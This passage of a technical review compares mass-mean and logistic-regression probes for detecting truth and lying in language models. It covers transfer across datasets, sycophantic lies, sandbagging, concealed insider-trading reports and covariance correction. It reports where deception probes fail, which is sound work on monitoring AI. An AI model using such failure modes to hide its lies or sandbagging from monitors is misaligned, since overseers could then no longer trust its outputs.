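Li and Kim's mass-mean probes also transferred between grammatical topics, for example from subject–verb agreement to other rules. They fitted each probe to one of 40 datasets and tested it on all 40. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes clearly beat probes fitted to shuffled labels in 94% of the pairs of training and test datasets, but in the tiny Pythia-14m they did so in only 8%. The result shows that a mass-mean direction can transfer well, but Li and Kim did not fit logistic-regression probes, so it does not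 show that a mass-mean direction transfers better.

### How far the target is from the training data

The clearest comparison of the two methods comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They collected 49 datasets of correct and incorrect answers and tested probes on eight of them, covering factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. They varied how close the training data were to the test data:

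- In the cross-task setting, the probes were trained only on other kinds of task.
- In the cross-domain setting, the training data also included other datasets for the same task.
- In the in-domain setting, they also included examples from the test dataset itself.

The table gives average accuracy for LLaMA-2-7B-chat.

| Setting | Mass-mean | Logistic regression | Mass-mean's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
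| Cross-task | 70.5% | 69.2% | +1.2 |
| Cross-domain | 69.5% | 71.4% | −1.9 |
| In-domain | 71.6% | 79.1% | −7.4 |

Logistic regression gains almost 10 points as the training data get closer to the target, while mass-mean gains about one. This fits the idea that logistic regression learns details of its training data, which help on similar data but can mislead on other data. In this experiment, though, avoiding those details gave mass-mean only a small lead on unfamiliar tasks.

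The lead also varies between datasets. Mass-mean was 12 points better on XSum but 9 points worse on CNN/DailyMail, although both consist of news summaries. Without XSum, logistic regression would have had the higher cross-task average. Mass-mean led on two other models, by 5.0 points on Mistral-7B and by 1.3 points on LLaMA-2-13B-chat, where it won on only three of the eight datasets.

Two details limit how far this result applies to reward models. Liu and colleagues fitted their probes to the outputs of selected attention heads, not to the hidden states after a layer. They also measured accuracy at a fixed threshold of zero, which can fall on a new dataset even if the probe ranks examples just as well.

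### Eighteen datasets and eight methods

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a LessWrong forum post by mishajw, uses a measure closer to a reward model's task. For most datasets, a probe succeeds when it scores the correct answer to a question above an incorrect one, which requires no threshold.

The author trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, one for each combination of eight methods, 18 datasets and 10 layers. Each probe had 400 training questions. The datasets range from simple statements about cities to sentiment in reviews, reading comprehension and science exams.

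To compare results across datasets, the author divides a probe's accuracy by that of a strong probe trained on the target dataset itself. This "recovered accuracy" can look high on difficult datasets. For example, if the strong probe is right 65% of the time, flipping a coin gives a recovered accuracy of 77%.

The best probe was a mass-mean direction from layer 21. It recovered 92.8% of the accuracy on average, although it was trained only on questions about which category a text belonged to. But it was the best of about 1,500 candidates, and changing its method, training dataset or layer made little difference. Most methods performed similarly when averaged over all datasets and layers, except LDA, which transferred poorly. Supervised methods, including mass-mean and logistic regression, tended to beat unsupervised ones.

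The author also fitted logistic regression after subtracting each question's average hidden state, which, like training on pairs, removes variation between questions. The subtraction changed the results less for logistic regression than for principal component analysis, an unsupervised method. The theoretical advantage of pairing therefore seems to have been modest on these datasets.

The training dataset mattered more than the method in some cases. Probes trained on pairs of city statements joined by "and" transferred best, far ahead of those trained on the other simple statements. The author had mixed most of those other statements with their opposites, and Marks suggested in a comment on the post that this might have hurt transfer. In Marks's experience with the 13B model, adding negations helped on other negated statements but usually slightly worsened transfer to plain ones.

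### Five kinds of truth in a larger model

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) chose logistic regression over mass-mean and LDA. They used Llama-3.3-70B and five sets of true and false claims: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They selected for transfer between topics, using the average AUROC of probes trained on one set and tested on the others.

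They chart the comparison in an appendix and state which combination performed best, but not by how much. The procedure also favored that combination, because they picked the five best layers using logistic regression and then compared the three methods on those layers. A mass-mean direction might have done better on a layer that was excluded.

They then tried penalty strengths from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{4}$ and chose $10^{-4}$. A heavier penalty moves logistic regression towards the mass-mean direction, so the choice of a light penalty also suggests that the mass-mean direction was not the best for these data.

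The chosen probes transferred well between the five topics. One trained on definitions, for example, ranked empirical claims with an AUROC of 0.99.

#### When the user has already stated an answer

The same probes almost completely failed on sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To create these examples, Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and math questions without context. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted its response as a lie. For comparison, they used cases where the same user stated the model's original answer and the model kept it.

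The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone cannot separate them. Ying and colleagues found similar results when they kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. For these questions, the honest response was right and the lie was wrong, but probes that could recognize false facts about triangles or Peter Pan could hardly distinguish the two. A reward model would face the same problem if a confident user suggested a wrong answer.

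The probes again had an AUROC of about 0.55 when a prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. In that test, a true statement counts as the lie because it goes against what the user asked for. A probe that tracked literal truth would therefore have scored far below 0.5, and one that tracked lying would have scored far above it. A probe trained on this dataset got about 0.28 on the five ordinary topics.

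All these transfer results are for logistic regression, so they don't show whether a mass-mean direction would also have failed. A probe trained on four of the ordinary topics transferred worse to sycophantic lies in the chat version of Llama-70B (AUROC 0.62) than in the base version (0.74). The chat model seems to represent sycophantic lies along a direction more separate from the one for other falsehoods.

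#### What joint training recovers

Ying and colleagues trained one logistic regression on all the domains together. It performed well on every domain, including sycophantic lying, and was about as accurate as the best probe for each. A single direction can therefore separate truth from falsehood, or honesty from lying, in all these settings, even though training on one domain does not find it.

The training data included labeled sycophantic lies, so this does not test transfer. It shows that the information was linearly available in the hidden states and that the failure came from the choice of direction. But a developer who did not expect this kind of lie would have had no examples for finding the better direction.

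### The same medical question in four styles

Most tests of transfer change several things at once, but *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* varies them separately. The researchers took 500 medical exam questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite each one, with a correct and an incorrect answer, in four styles: a textbook, a patient's message, a clinical note and casual online writing. They trained probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on all four versions of the other 100.

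When the style changed, average AUROC fell by 0.095 for logistic regression and 0.075 for mass-mean. Mass-mean lost less in all four models, even though the researchers had chosen the layers using logistic regression. The difference was largest on clinical notes, which are full of abbreviations and sentence fragments. There, mass-mean's AUROC was on average 0.070 higher than logistic regression's.

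A change of topic did less damage. Logistic regression lost only 0.03 AUROC when trained on some medical specialties and tested on others. It lost 0.12 and 0.21 on two sets of questions from different medical exams. Rewriting questions from the harder set in the style of the training questions left AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.559 compared with 0.561. The researchers suspect that the way that exam's wrong answers were written caused the drop. They tested mass-mean only on the changes of style, so its small advantage there may not extend to new exams.

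### Lies instead of false statements

Deception probes face more varied shifts, because models lie for different reasons and about different things. Several recent tests use Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model says when nothing pushes it to lie.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared mass-mean and logistic-regression probes. Their training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a separate dataset of truthful and deceptive answers. They tested the probes on four kinds of lies in Liars' Bench, using activations from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at 20% and 66% of its depth. The table gives the AUROC.

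| What the model lies about | Logistic, 20% | Mass-mean, 20% | Logistic, 66% | Mass-mean, 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, to win a game | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Knowing hazardous information | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Logistic regression averages 0.47 over the table and mass-mean averages 0.41, both below chance. The entire difference comes from the game in the first row. On the other three kinds of lies, the two methods are nearly tied, at 0.36 and 0.37. Results for Gemma-2-27B were similar, with averages of 0.50 and 0.46 and most of the gap again in the first row.

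In the last row, both methods rank most lies, which are denials such as "I do not know the answer", as more honest than the honest answers. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that both probes learned a feature that correlates positively with lying in DolusChat but negatively here. Switching between the two directions did little to prevent the reversal.

#### A mean difference from role-play

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, found that a mean-difference direction had a large advantage over logistic regression, but the two were trained on different data. For the mean difference, they had models answer questions in 12 deceptive and 13 honest roles, then took the difference between the average states of the two groups. They compared this persona direction with logistic regressions, each trained on a single dataset of lies.

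On Llama-3.3-70B, the persona direction had an average AUROC of 0.916 on new datasets, compared with 0.732 for logistic regression. It also did better on Mistral and Gemma, by 0.094 and 0.175. On Qwen it did worse, at 0.453 against 0.559. These comparisons don't show how much of the difference is due to the method, because one direction came from role-play and the other from actual lies.

A further test on Llama suggests that the training data mattered at least as much. When Al Zami and colleagues trained the logistic regression on five datasets together, its average rose from 0.732 to 0.850. With denials of hazardous knowledge excluded from the targets, it averaged 0.915, compared with 0.917 for the persona direction. The persona direction's remaining advantage came from those denials, where it mostly picks up the wording. Among replies that all read "I do not know the answer", the persona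 direction separated lies from honest answers no better than the best 2.5% of random directions.

The result also changed on eight datasets from a lie-detection competition, where the persona direction averaged 0.705 and a logistic regression trained on honest and deceptive instructions reached 0.784.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies use different models, training data, layers, penalties and tokens. The table compares the gap between mass-mean and logistic regression with the effect of another choice in the same study.

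| Study | Gap between the methods | Effect of another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1.2 points of accuracy | 15 to 20 points from training on many datasets instead of one |
| *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness* | 0.02 AUROC | 0.06 from training on all four styles |
| Moustafa and colleagues | 0.09 AUROC | 0.15 from changing the layer |

The last row gives the average size of the differences, regardless of which method or layer did better.

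#### Training data

When Liu and colleagues trained probes only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy on the eight test datasets was 54.4% for logistic regression and 50.7% for mass-mean. Training on many other datasets raised accuracy to 69.2% for logistic regression and 70.5% for mass-mean. Mass-mean went from slightly behind to slightly ahead, so the better method can depend on how varied the training data are.

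The number of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, and 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The same experiments also add context to the GENIES comparison with fine-tuning, because fine-tuning transferred worse than the probes after training on one kind of task but considerably better after training on many.

More variety does not always help. Moustafa and colleagues trained logistic regressions on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, separately and together, and the mixture was never the best choice. Al Zami and colleagues found that more diverse role-play questions did not improve their persona direction. The results may differ because, by the algebra of opposites, a new dataset helps if a misleading feature reverses or disappears in it, but only reinforces the feature if it still correlates with the label.

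#### The penalty

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) leaves a logistic-regression probe out of its main analysis because the direction that logistic regression finds depends on the regularization penalty. The earlier study it builds on used no penalty.

The penalty can change a study's conclusions. Ying and colleagues found that, in the Qwen models, chat training separated sycophantic lies from other falsehoods only when they used a penalty of 1, not the $10^{-4}$ from their main experiments.

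In the medical study, mass-mean did better than logistic regression on clinical notes. The researchers think this is because the L2 penalty tied logistic regression too closely to the textbook style. But a heavier penalty would have moved its direction closer to mass-mean's, so the penalty may instead have been too light.

#### Tokens and layers

An answer has many tokens, and researchers can use the last one, average them all, or treat each as a separate training example. The choice affects the two methods differently. Mass-mean gives the same direction whether researchers average each answer first or use every token separately, as long as all answers have the same length. If lengths differ, using every token separately gives longer answers more weight.

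For logistic regression, separate tokens add a kind of variation that averaging later removes. Let $\Sigma_a$ be the covariance between answers with the same label and $\Sigma_k$ the covariance between tokens within an answer. If the tokens vary independently, then

$$\Sigma_{\text{separate tokens}} = \Sigma_a + \Sigma_k, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{average of } L \text{ tokens}} = \Sigma_a + \tfrac{1}{L}\Sigma_k$$

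A logistic regression trained on separate tokens corrects for the covariance across those tokens. If it then scores averaged answers, it partly corrects for variation that averaging has removed. Moustafa and colleagues trained their probes on separate tokens and tested them on averages, which may have put logistic regression at a disadvantage. Ying and colleagues tried all three training options and chose to train on averages.

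The choice of tokens to average over can matter as much as the choice of method. In the lie-detection competition, Al Zami and colleagues raised the persona direction's average score from 0.705 to 0.799 by including the model's reasoning tokens. This 0.094 gain is larger than the original 0.079 gap to logistic regression.

The choice of layer had the largest effect. Al Zami and colleagues trained a logistic regression on honest and deceptive instructions to Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on denials of hazardous knowledge. Its AUROC was 0.109 at layer 20, far below chance, and 0.936 at layer 40 with the same training recipe.

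## When does correcting for covariance help, and when does it hurt?

Correcting a mass-mean direction for covariance helps when nuisance features vary in the same way in the source and target data and there are enough source examples to measure that variation. If either condition fails, the corrected direction can rank answers worse than the plain mass-mean direction. The correction usually helps on held-out source data if the covariance estimate is stable, but the evidence on shifted data is divided.

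### When a nuisance feature changes direction

Multiplying the mean difference by the inverse covariance tilts the probe until the nuisance features in the source data have little effect on its score. The tilt then stays fixed. On the target data, the earlier formula for AUROC applies with the target's own mean difference $\delta_T$ and within-class covariance $\Sigma_T$ in the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

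$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{SNR}_T(w)}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SNR}_T(w) = \frac{w \cdot \delta_T}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma_T\, w}}$$

If the two classes have different covariances, $\Sigma_T$ is their average. The formula assumes that scores within each class are normally distributed, and Ying and colleagues found that most real probe scores are fairly close to normal. Skewness was within ±0.5 in 73% of cases and excess kurtosis was within ±1 in 79% (both are 0 for a normal distribution).

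Suppose that hidden states have two numbers, the mean difference is $(2, 0)$, and each number has independent noise of variance 0.25. A nuisance feature of variance 4 moves the states of both classes along $(0.6, 0.8)$. The source covariance and the corrected direction are then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.69 & 1.92 \\ 1.92 & 2.81 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\delta \propto (2.81, -1.92)$$

When the nuisance feature moves a state by one unit, the mass-mean score changes by 0.6, while the corrected score, with its direction scaled to length 1, changes by only 0.04. The correction also narrows the gap between the class averages from 2 to 1.65, but it reduces the noise proportionally more, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises from 1.54 to 3.25 and AUROC rises from 0.86 to 0.99.

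Suppose that in the target data the same feature moves states along $(0.6, -0.8)$. For example, longer answers might have raised both numbers in the source data but raise the first and lower the second in the target data. The mass-mean score doesn't depend on the second number, so its AUROC stays at 0.86. The corrected score subtracts the second number, which cancelled the nuisance feature's effect in the source data but adds to it in the target data. The corrected score therefore changes by 0.95 for each unit of nuisance movement, and its AUROC drops to 0.72.

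The table gives the AUROC for these and three other kinds of target data. The mean difference and the independent noise are the same in every row.

| Nuisance feature in the target data | Mass-mean | Covariance-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the source data | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Same direction, four times the variance | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Along $(0, 1)$ | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Along $(0.6, -0.8)$ | 0.86 | 0.72 |

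The correction helps more when the nuisance feature grows stronger without changing direction, and it does almost no harm when the feature disappears. It hurts when the feature's direction changes far enough. In this example, the feature has to turn about 17 degrees away from the mean difference before the corrected direction performs worse than the uncorrected one.

In a reward model, nuisance features of the prompt, such as its topic, cancel when we compare two responses to that prompt. The row with no nuisance feature then gives the share of pairs that each direction ranks correctly, regardless of how the topic changes in the target data. Features that can differ between the two responses, such as length and tone, can still distort the ranking.

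#### Using the target's covariance instead

All of the loss in the last row comes from using the wrong covariance, because the mean difference hasn't changed. Correcting the source mean difference with the target covariance gives $(2.81, 1.92)$ and restores the AUROC to 0.99. This doesn't require target labels, because the covariance of all target states together gives the same direction as the within-class covariance.

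The method is less safe if the mean difference changes too. The overall covariance of the target states then includes variation between the target's good and bad answers, and the correction partly suppresses that signal along with the noise. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on domain adaptation, or adapting a model to new data, that matches source and target statistics in a related way.

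Experiments on language models confirm how much the target's covariance matters. Ying and colleagues studied five kinds of truth and compared each source probe with a probe trained on the target data, using a cosine weighted by the target covariance. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in the source probes' AUROC on the target data, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Some pairs of probes had an ordinary cosine near zero even though one transferred almost perfectly to the other's data.

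Correlations between the numbers in a hidden state are an essential part of that covariance. In their later paper, Ying and colleagues repeated the test on general language benchmarks. The weighted cosine explained 94% of the variation when it used the full covariance, but only 0.2% when it used only each number's variance. Standardizing the data uses only those variances, so it is a poor substitute for the full correction. The weighted cosine needs a probe trained on labeled target data, so it can explain why a probe transferred but can't predict transfer without target labels.

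### Too few examples to measure the covariance

The correction can also fail when the source and target data come from the same distribution, because researchers often estimate the covariance matrix from only a few thousand examples. For 4,096-dimensional hidden states, that matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries.

For Gaussian data there is a standard result for how much this costs. Suppose that the mean difference is known exactly and that one estimates the covariance from $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, with $n$ larger than $d$. On average, the corrected direction keeps the following share of the best possible squared signal-to-noise ratio:

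$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}^2(\text{estimated})}{\mathrm{SNR}^2(\text{best})} \approx 1 - \frac{d}{n}$$

With twice as many examples as dimensions, the corrected direction loses half of its squared signal-to-noise ratio. In the example above, the ratio would fall from its best value of 3.25 to about 2.30, and AUROC would fall from 0.99 to 0.95. The mass-mean direction doesn't use the covariance, so its AUROC would still be 0.86. With 4,096 dimensions, the same best ratio and the same mass-mean ratio, the mass-mean direction would do better than the corrected one if there were fewer than about 5,300 examples.

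This problem does not show up in the training data. For Llama-3.3-70B, Ying and colleagues calculated the signal-to-noise ratio of the best direction on the training half of each of ten truthfulness datasets. The ratios ranged from 88 to 478, which would put the average scores of true and false statements at least 88 standard deviations apart. But each training half had at most about 2,000 examples, and each hidden state has 8,192 numbers, so most of the apparent separation is probably an artifact of the small samples.

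#### What shrinkage repairs

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) used LDA at every layer of a language model to find directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts. A small neural network then classified each prompt by how its score changed from layer to layer. When training examples were scarce, leaving out shrinkage lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, by up to 27 points.

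With shrinkage, directions from separate random splits of the data had a cosine above 0.97 at every layer. This stability means the estimate is no longer mostly noise, but it doesn't prove that the correction is good, because very heavy shrinkage returns the mass-mean direction, which is already stable.

The Ledoit–Wolf method of choosing the amount of shrinkage can fail on very small samples. It estimates the noise in the covariance from how much the contributions of individual examples differ. When a class has only two examples and its covariance is estimated separately, the examples lie at equal distances on opposite sides of their mean, so their contributions are identical. The estimated noise is then zero, and the method applies no shrinkage. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026), a study of text classification from a handful of examples, avoids this by first pooling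 deviations from the class means across all classes, and warns that some software libraries shrink each class's covariance separately.

Ordinary shrinkage pulls all variances towards their average by the same proportion. Holstege and colleagues use a nonlinear version that keeps the eigenvectors of the covariance but adjusts the variance along each one separately. This can leave large, well-measured variances almost unchanged while correcting the unreliable small ones.

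#### A correction in small steps

Partial least squares can add the correction gradually, by building a short list of directions from the labels and the covariance. With two classes, the first direction is the mass-mean direction, and each further one uses more of the covariance. Lee and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to these few directions in their study of hallucinated text. The average AUROC rose from 0.834 with the mass-mean direction alone to 0.910 with two directions and 0.941 with five. Their best logistic regression on all dimensions reached 0.952.

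A single additional direction captured most of the available gain. With 200 or fewer training examples, using three directions worked better than logistic regression on the full hidden states, which did better only from about 500 examples. All these tests used held-out data from the source dataset, so they show how to limit estimation error but don't test transfer.

#### What shrinkage doesn't repair

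Shrinkage only partly protects against a nuisance feature changing direction. In the two-number example, suppose we add the identity matrix times 2.25, the average within-class variance, to the covariance matrix. The AUROC falls from 0.99 to 0.96 on source data and rises from 0.72 to 0.77 on data with the turned nuisance feature, still well below the mass-mean direction's 0.86. More shrinkage would bring the corrected direction closer to the mass-mean direction but would give up more of the gain on source data.

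Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage doesn't take the target data into account either. It is designed to estimate the source covariance accurately, so it shrinks less as the number of source examples grows. A larger source dataset therefore reduces the estimation error but can leave the probe more exposed to a change in the nuisance features.

### Gains on familiar data and losses on new data

Comparing the corrected and uncorrected directions on held-out source data can distinguish the two causes. If the corrected direction does worse there, the cause is the covariance estimate. If it does better there but worse on the target data, the more likely cause is a change in the covariance or the mean difference.

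In the forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?*, LDA transferred so poorly between 18 datasets that the author suspected a bug. But the code called a standard software library, and LDA did better than the other methods on held-out data from the dataset it was trained on. Marks commented that he had seen the same pattern in his own experiments, where LDA improved results on data like its training data but generalized worse than the plain difference of means.

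Estimation error may still have added to the losses. Each probe had only 400 training questions, while each Llama-2-13B hidden state has 5,120 dimensions. With so few examples, LDA can rely on directions in which the training data hardly vary. The probe does well on other questions from the same dataset if they also vary little in those directions, but questions from a dataset with a different format may vary much more, and the probe may do worse on them.

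Marks and Tegmark treat the covariance as known only for data like the training set, so their published transfer results for mass-mean probes don't test the correction. Mallen and colleagues did test it, and in their hardest test LDA scored 0.60, compared with 0.69 for mass-mean.

Lee and colleagues improved their result from 0.834 to 0.920 with shrinkage LDA, but without distribution shift, so this does not justify always correcting. The mean differences of their three datasets were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of about 0.12. If the states of a new dataset varied as much along the old mean difference as along the new one, a mass-mean probe from the old dataset would have an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the new data. Whether the correction would raise or lower that figure depends on the new dataset's covariance, which the ordinary cosine does not account for.

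#### Cases where the correction transfers

Two studies suggest that using the covariance can also help on new data. Mohammad and Bayazıt trained their probes on one dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on that dataset and seven others. LDA with shrinkage beat the plain mean difference by 0.5 to 0.8 points of F1. The gain is small and applies to the complete system rather than to a single direction.

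They attribute it to prompts within each class varying in length, wording and rhetorical style. This fits the condition for a useful correction. Prompts in almost any dataset vary in length and style, so if a model encodes these features consistently, a probe that learns to ignore them on one dataset will also ignore them on another.

In the other case, a comparison by Ying and colleagues, logistic regression with a light penalty transferred better between topics than mass-mean did. Their five topics were very different but were presented similarly. In four of them, every claim was an assistant's reply to the same request for a fact, and the same language model wrote the true claims and their false versions. The topics may therefore have shared many nuisance features. LDA, which uses the covariance most fully, didn't come first in this comparison either.

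The true and false claims were also mixed together along the directions in which the hidden states varied most. Although each state has 8,192 numbers, the states' variation was equivalent to that of fewer than 200 independent dimensions with equal variance. Because most of the variation was in a few directions that are only weakly related to truth, reducing their influence could improve a mass-mean probe considerably, provided that they remain uninformative in the target data.

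### Keeping only some principal components

Another option is to remove most directions instead of reweighting them all. Yoo and Skapars (2026) did this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* using principal components, which are orthogonal directions ordered by how much the source data vary along them. They trained logistic regressions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate honest from deceptive replies in role-play scenarios. They tested the probes on other kinds of deception, including sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) and reports by a model that may be concealing insider trading.

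The researchers kept the 100 components with the most variance and searched them for a useful subset. At each step they added the component that most improved AUROC on labeled target examples, but they always fitted the probe's weights on source data. They stopped when no component raised AUROC by more than 0.001, and measured the result on target examples left out of the search. The table gives the AUROC for the two targets where the original probe did worst.

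| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on source data, all dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on source data, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on source data, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on target data, top 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

About 15 components were enough for a source-trained probe to come close to one trained on the target data. The hidden states contained a signal useful in both settings, but the original probe had mixed it with directions that didn't transfer.

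The algebra of principal components shows what the selection changed. The source data are uncorrelated along these components. Let $\delta_k$ be the mean difference along component $k$ and $e_k$ the total variance along it. Up to a common factor, the weights are

$$w_k^{\text{mass-mean}} = \delta_k, \qquad w_k^{\text{LDA}} = \frac{\delta_k}{e_k}$$

Neither formula depends on which other components the probe uses, so dropping a component sets its weight to zero and leaves the proportions among the others unchanged. This is only approximately true for logistic regression, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from ignoring harmful components rather than from rebalancing the useful ones. One could select components for a mass-mean probe in the same way, but Yoo and Skapars didn't test this.

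#### Choosing components without target labels

The components with the highest variance were not reliably the useful ones. When Yoo and Skapars selected the same number of components by highest variance instead of using labels, the probe matched the label-guided selection only on the easiest target, a second insider-trading dataset on which the original probe already scored 0.874. It fell far behind on the other two targets.

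Discarding low-variance directions hurts performance much less on familiar data. In the hallucination study, a logistic regression scored 0.929 on the top 100 components and 0.952 on all dimensions. Discarding these directions can therefore control estimation error without solving the transfer problem.

Ranking components by their weight in the source-trained probe also failed, because the resulting probe transferred only about as well as the original. This suggests that the components that mattered most on the source data were largely the wrong ones for the target data.

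Ranking components by their weight in a target-trained probe led to below-chance results on sandbagging. This may be because a component can separate honest from deceptive replies in both datasets but in opposite directions. Weights fitted on the source data would then have the wrong sign.

The language model's selection used no target data. For each component, the model described the source examples at the two extremes and rated how likely the contrast was to carry over to other kinds of deception. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received the highest rating in two separate runs. This selection closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the label-guided selection on the insider trading report, but only 25% on sandbagging.

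A developer without target labels could use the language model's selection but not the label-guided one, so 0.929 and 0.832 are upper limits on what selection might achieve. The experiments also cover only one model, one layer and one source dataset.

### How much covariance logistic regression uses

The results for LDA apply to logistic regression only in part, because the L2 penalty determines how strongly logistic regression corrects for covariance. Holstege and colleagues make this visible by rewriting the penalty in whitened coordinates, where every direction has a variance of 1. Let $v_k$ be the amount by which the score changes when a hidden state moves one standard deviation along component $k$. Then

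$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 = \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{e_k}$$

For the same influence on the score, the L2 penalty on the probe's weights is 100 times as large along a component with variance 0.04 as along one with variance 4. The penalty therefore reduces the probe's use of low-variance directions, which a full covariance correction magnifies. A heavy penalty, like shrinkage, protects against poorly measured variances. It also limits how far the probe can tilt away from nuisance features in the source data.

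In the hallucination study, as in Sadeghi and Becker's, the best probe for familiar data used a partial correction. Lee and colleagues' best penalty was $C = 0.001$ on standardized data, with roughly 3,300 to 16,000 training examples. By the earlier approximation for heavy penalties, this is similar to adding 0.25 to 1.2 times the average variance to the covariance, close to the range that Sadeghi and Becker found best for their corrected directions. Weakening the penalty to $C = 1$ lowered the AUROC from 0.957 to 0.935 on instruction-tuned models, in a test without distribution shift.

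#### Whitening changes what the penalty does

If one whitens the data before fitting, the penalty treats all directions equally. A heavy penalty then no longer leads to the mass-mean direction. In whitened coordinates, logistic regression on balanced classes approaches the whitened mean difference, $\Sigma_{\mathrm{tot}}^{-1/2}\delta$. To apply these weights to the original hidden states, one multiplies by $\Sigma_{\mathrm{tot}}^{-1/2}$ again:

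$$w \propto \Sigma_{\mathrm{tot}}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{tot}}^{-1/2}\,\delta = \Sigma_{\mathrm{tot}}^{-1}\delta \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

This is the LDA direction, which Marks and Tegmark similarly describe as a mass-mean probe on whitened data. The same heavy penalty can thus produce a mass-mean probe on raw hidden states and an LDA probe on whitened ones, so comparing penalties means little unless researchers also report how they prepared the data.

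Experiments with whitening have produced mixed results. Holstege and colleagues found that it makes logistic regression rely less on high-variance spurious cues, and they contrast this with a 2021 study by Wadia and colleagues in which whitening could hurt generalization. Whitening also hurt logistic regression in the hallucination study, even on familiar data. Holstege and colleagues use nonlinear shrinkage to keep whitening from amplifying noise in low-variance directions, which may explain some of the difference in results.

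#### A shift in writing style

In the medical study *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, mass-mean outperformed logistic regression on clinical notes after training on textbook prose, possibly because logistic regression corrected for the wrong covariance. When the researchers read the hidden states at a different token, both probes were less accurate, but mass-mean's lead on clinical notes grew to 0.118 AUROC and its average lead over all styles grew to 0.027.

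A change in covariance would produce this pattern, but so would a change in the mean difference that favors the mass-mean direction. Fitting LDA with shrinkage to the same textbook states would help distinguish these two explanations. One could then correct the textbook mean difference with the covariance of unlabeled clinical notes. If that restored the lost accuracy, the textbook covariance would be the likely cause of the loss.

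## Does the mass-mean direction transfer because the model itself uses it?

The model's own use of the mass-mean direction probably explains only part of why it transfers. Pushing hidden states along a mass-mean direction usually changes a model's answers more than pushing them along a logistic-regression direction. But a direction that changes answers strongly can still rank new answers poorly. In the most direct test, results from one model support the idea that the directions a model uses also transfer better, but results from another do not clearly support it.

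### The argument from causation

Mallen and colleagues suggest this explanation for their results. They cite an argument from earlier work on causal inference that predictors hold up better under distribution shift if they rely on causes rather than correlated features.

Suppose a model uses one direction in its hidden states to choose between the answers "TRUE" and "FALSE", and longer statements happen to be true more often in the source data. A probe could predict the labels from either that direction or statement length. The link between length and truth may disappear in the target data, but if the model still answers correctly there, its later layers probably still use the same direction.

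For this explanation to hold, mass-mean directions must be closer than logistic-regression directions to the directions the model uses, and that closeness must improve the ranking of new answers. Most experiments test only the first condition.

The argument also has a weakness for reward models. A direction that controls the model's answer is a good guide to that answer, but a reward model is most useful when the answer is wrong.

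### Turning false statements into true ones

Marks and Tegmark tested both kinds of direction by steering, which means changing a model's hidden states as it runs. They gave LLaMA-2 models two labeled statements about Spanish words, then a new one followed by "This statement is:". They added a probe's direction to the hidden states at the end of the new statement if it was false, and subtracted the direction if it was true. None of the directions came from statements about Spanish, so the test includes a change of topic.

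The result is a normalized indirect effect (NIE). Let $D$ be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the difference between the model's probabilities for the two answers, and let $D'$ be its value after the intervention. For false statements,

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{D'_{\text{false}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

If $D$ is 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, a push that raises $D$ for false statements to 0.37 has an NIE of 0.77. An NIE of 0 means the push had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means the model now labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. For pushes that move true statements toward "FALSE", the formula swaps the two classes.

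Each cell below gives the NIE for false to true, then for true to false.

| Training data | Logistic, 13B | Mass-mean, 13B | Logistic, 70B | Mass-mean, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
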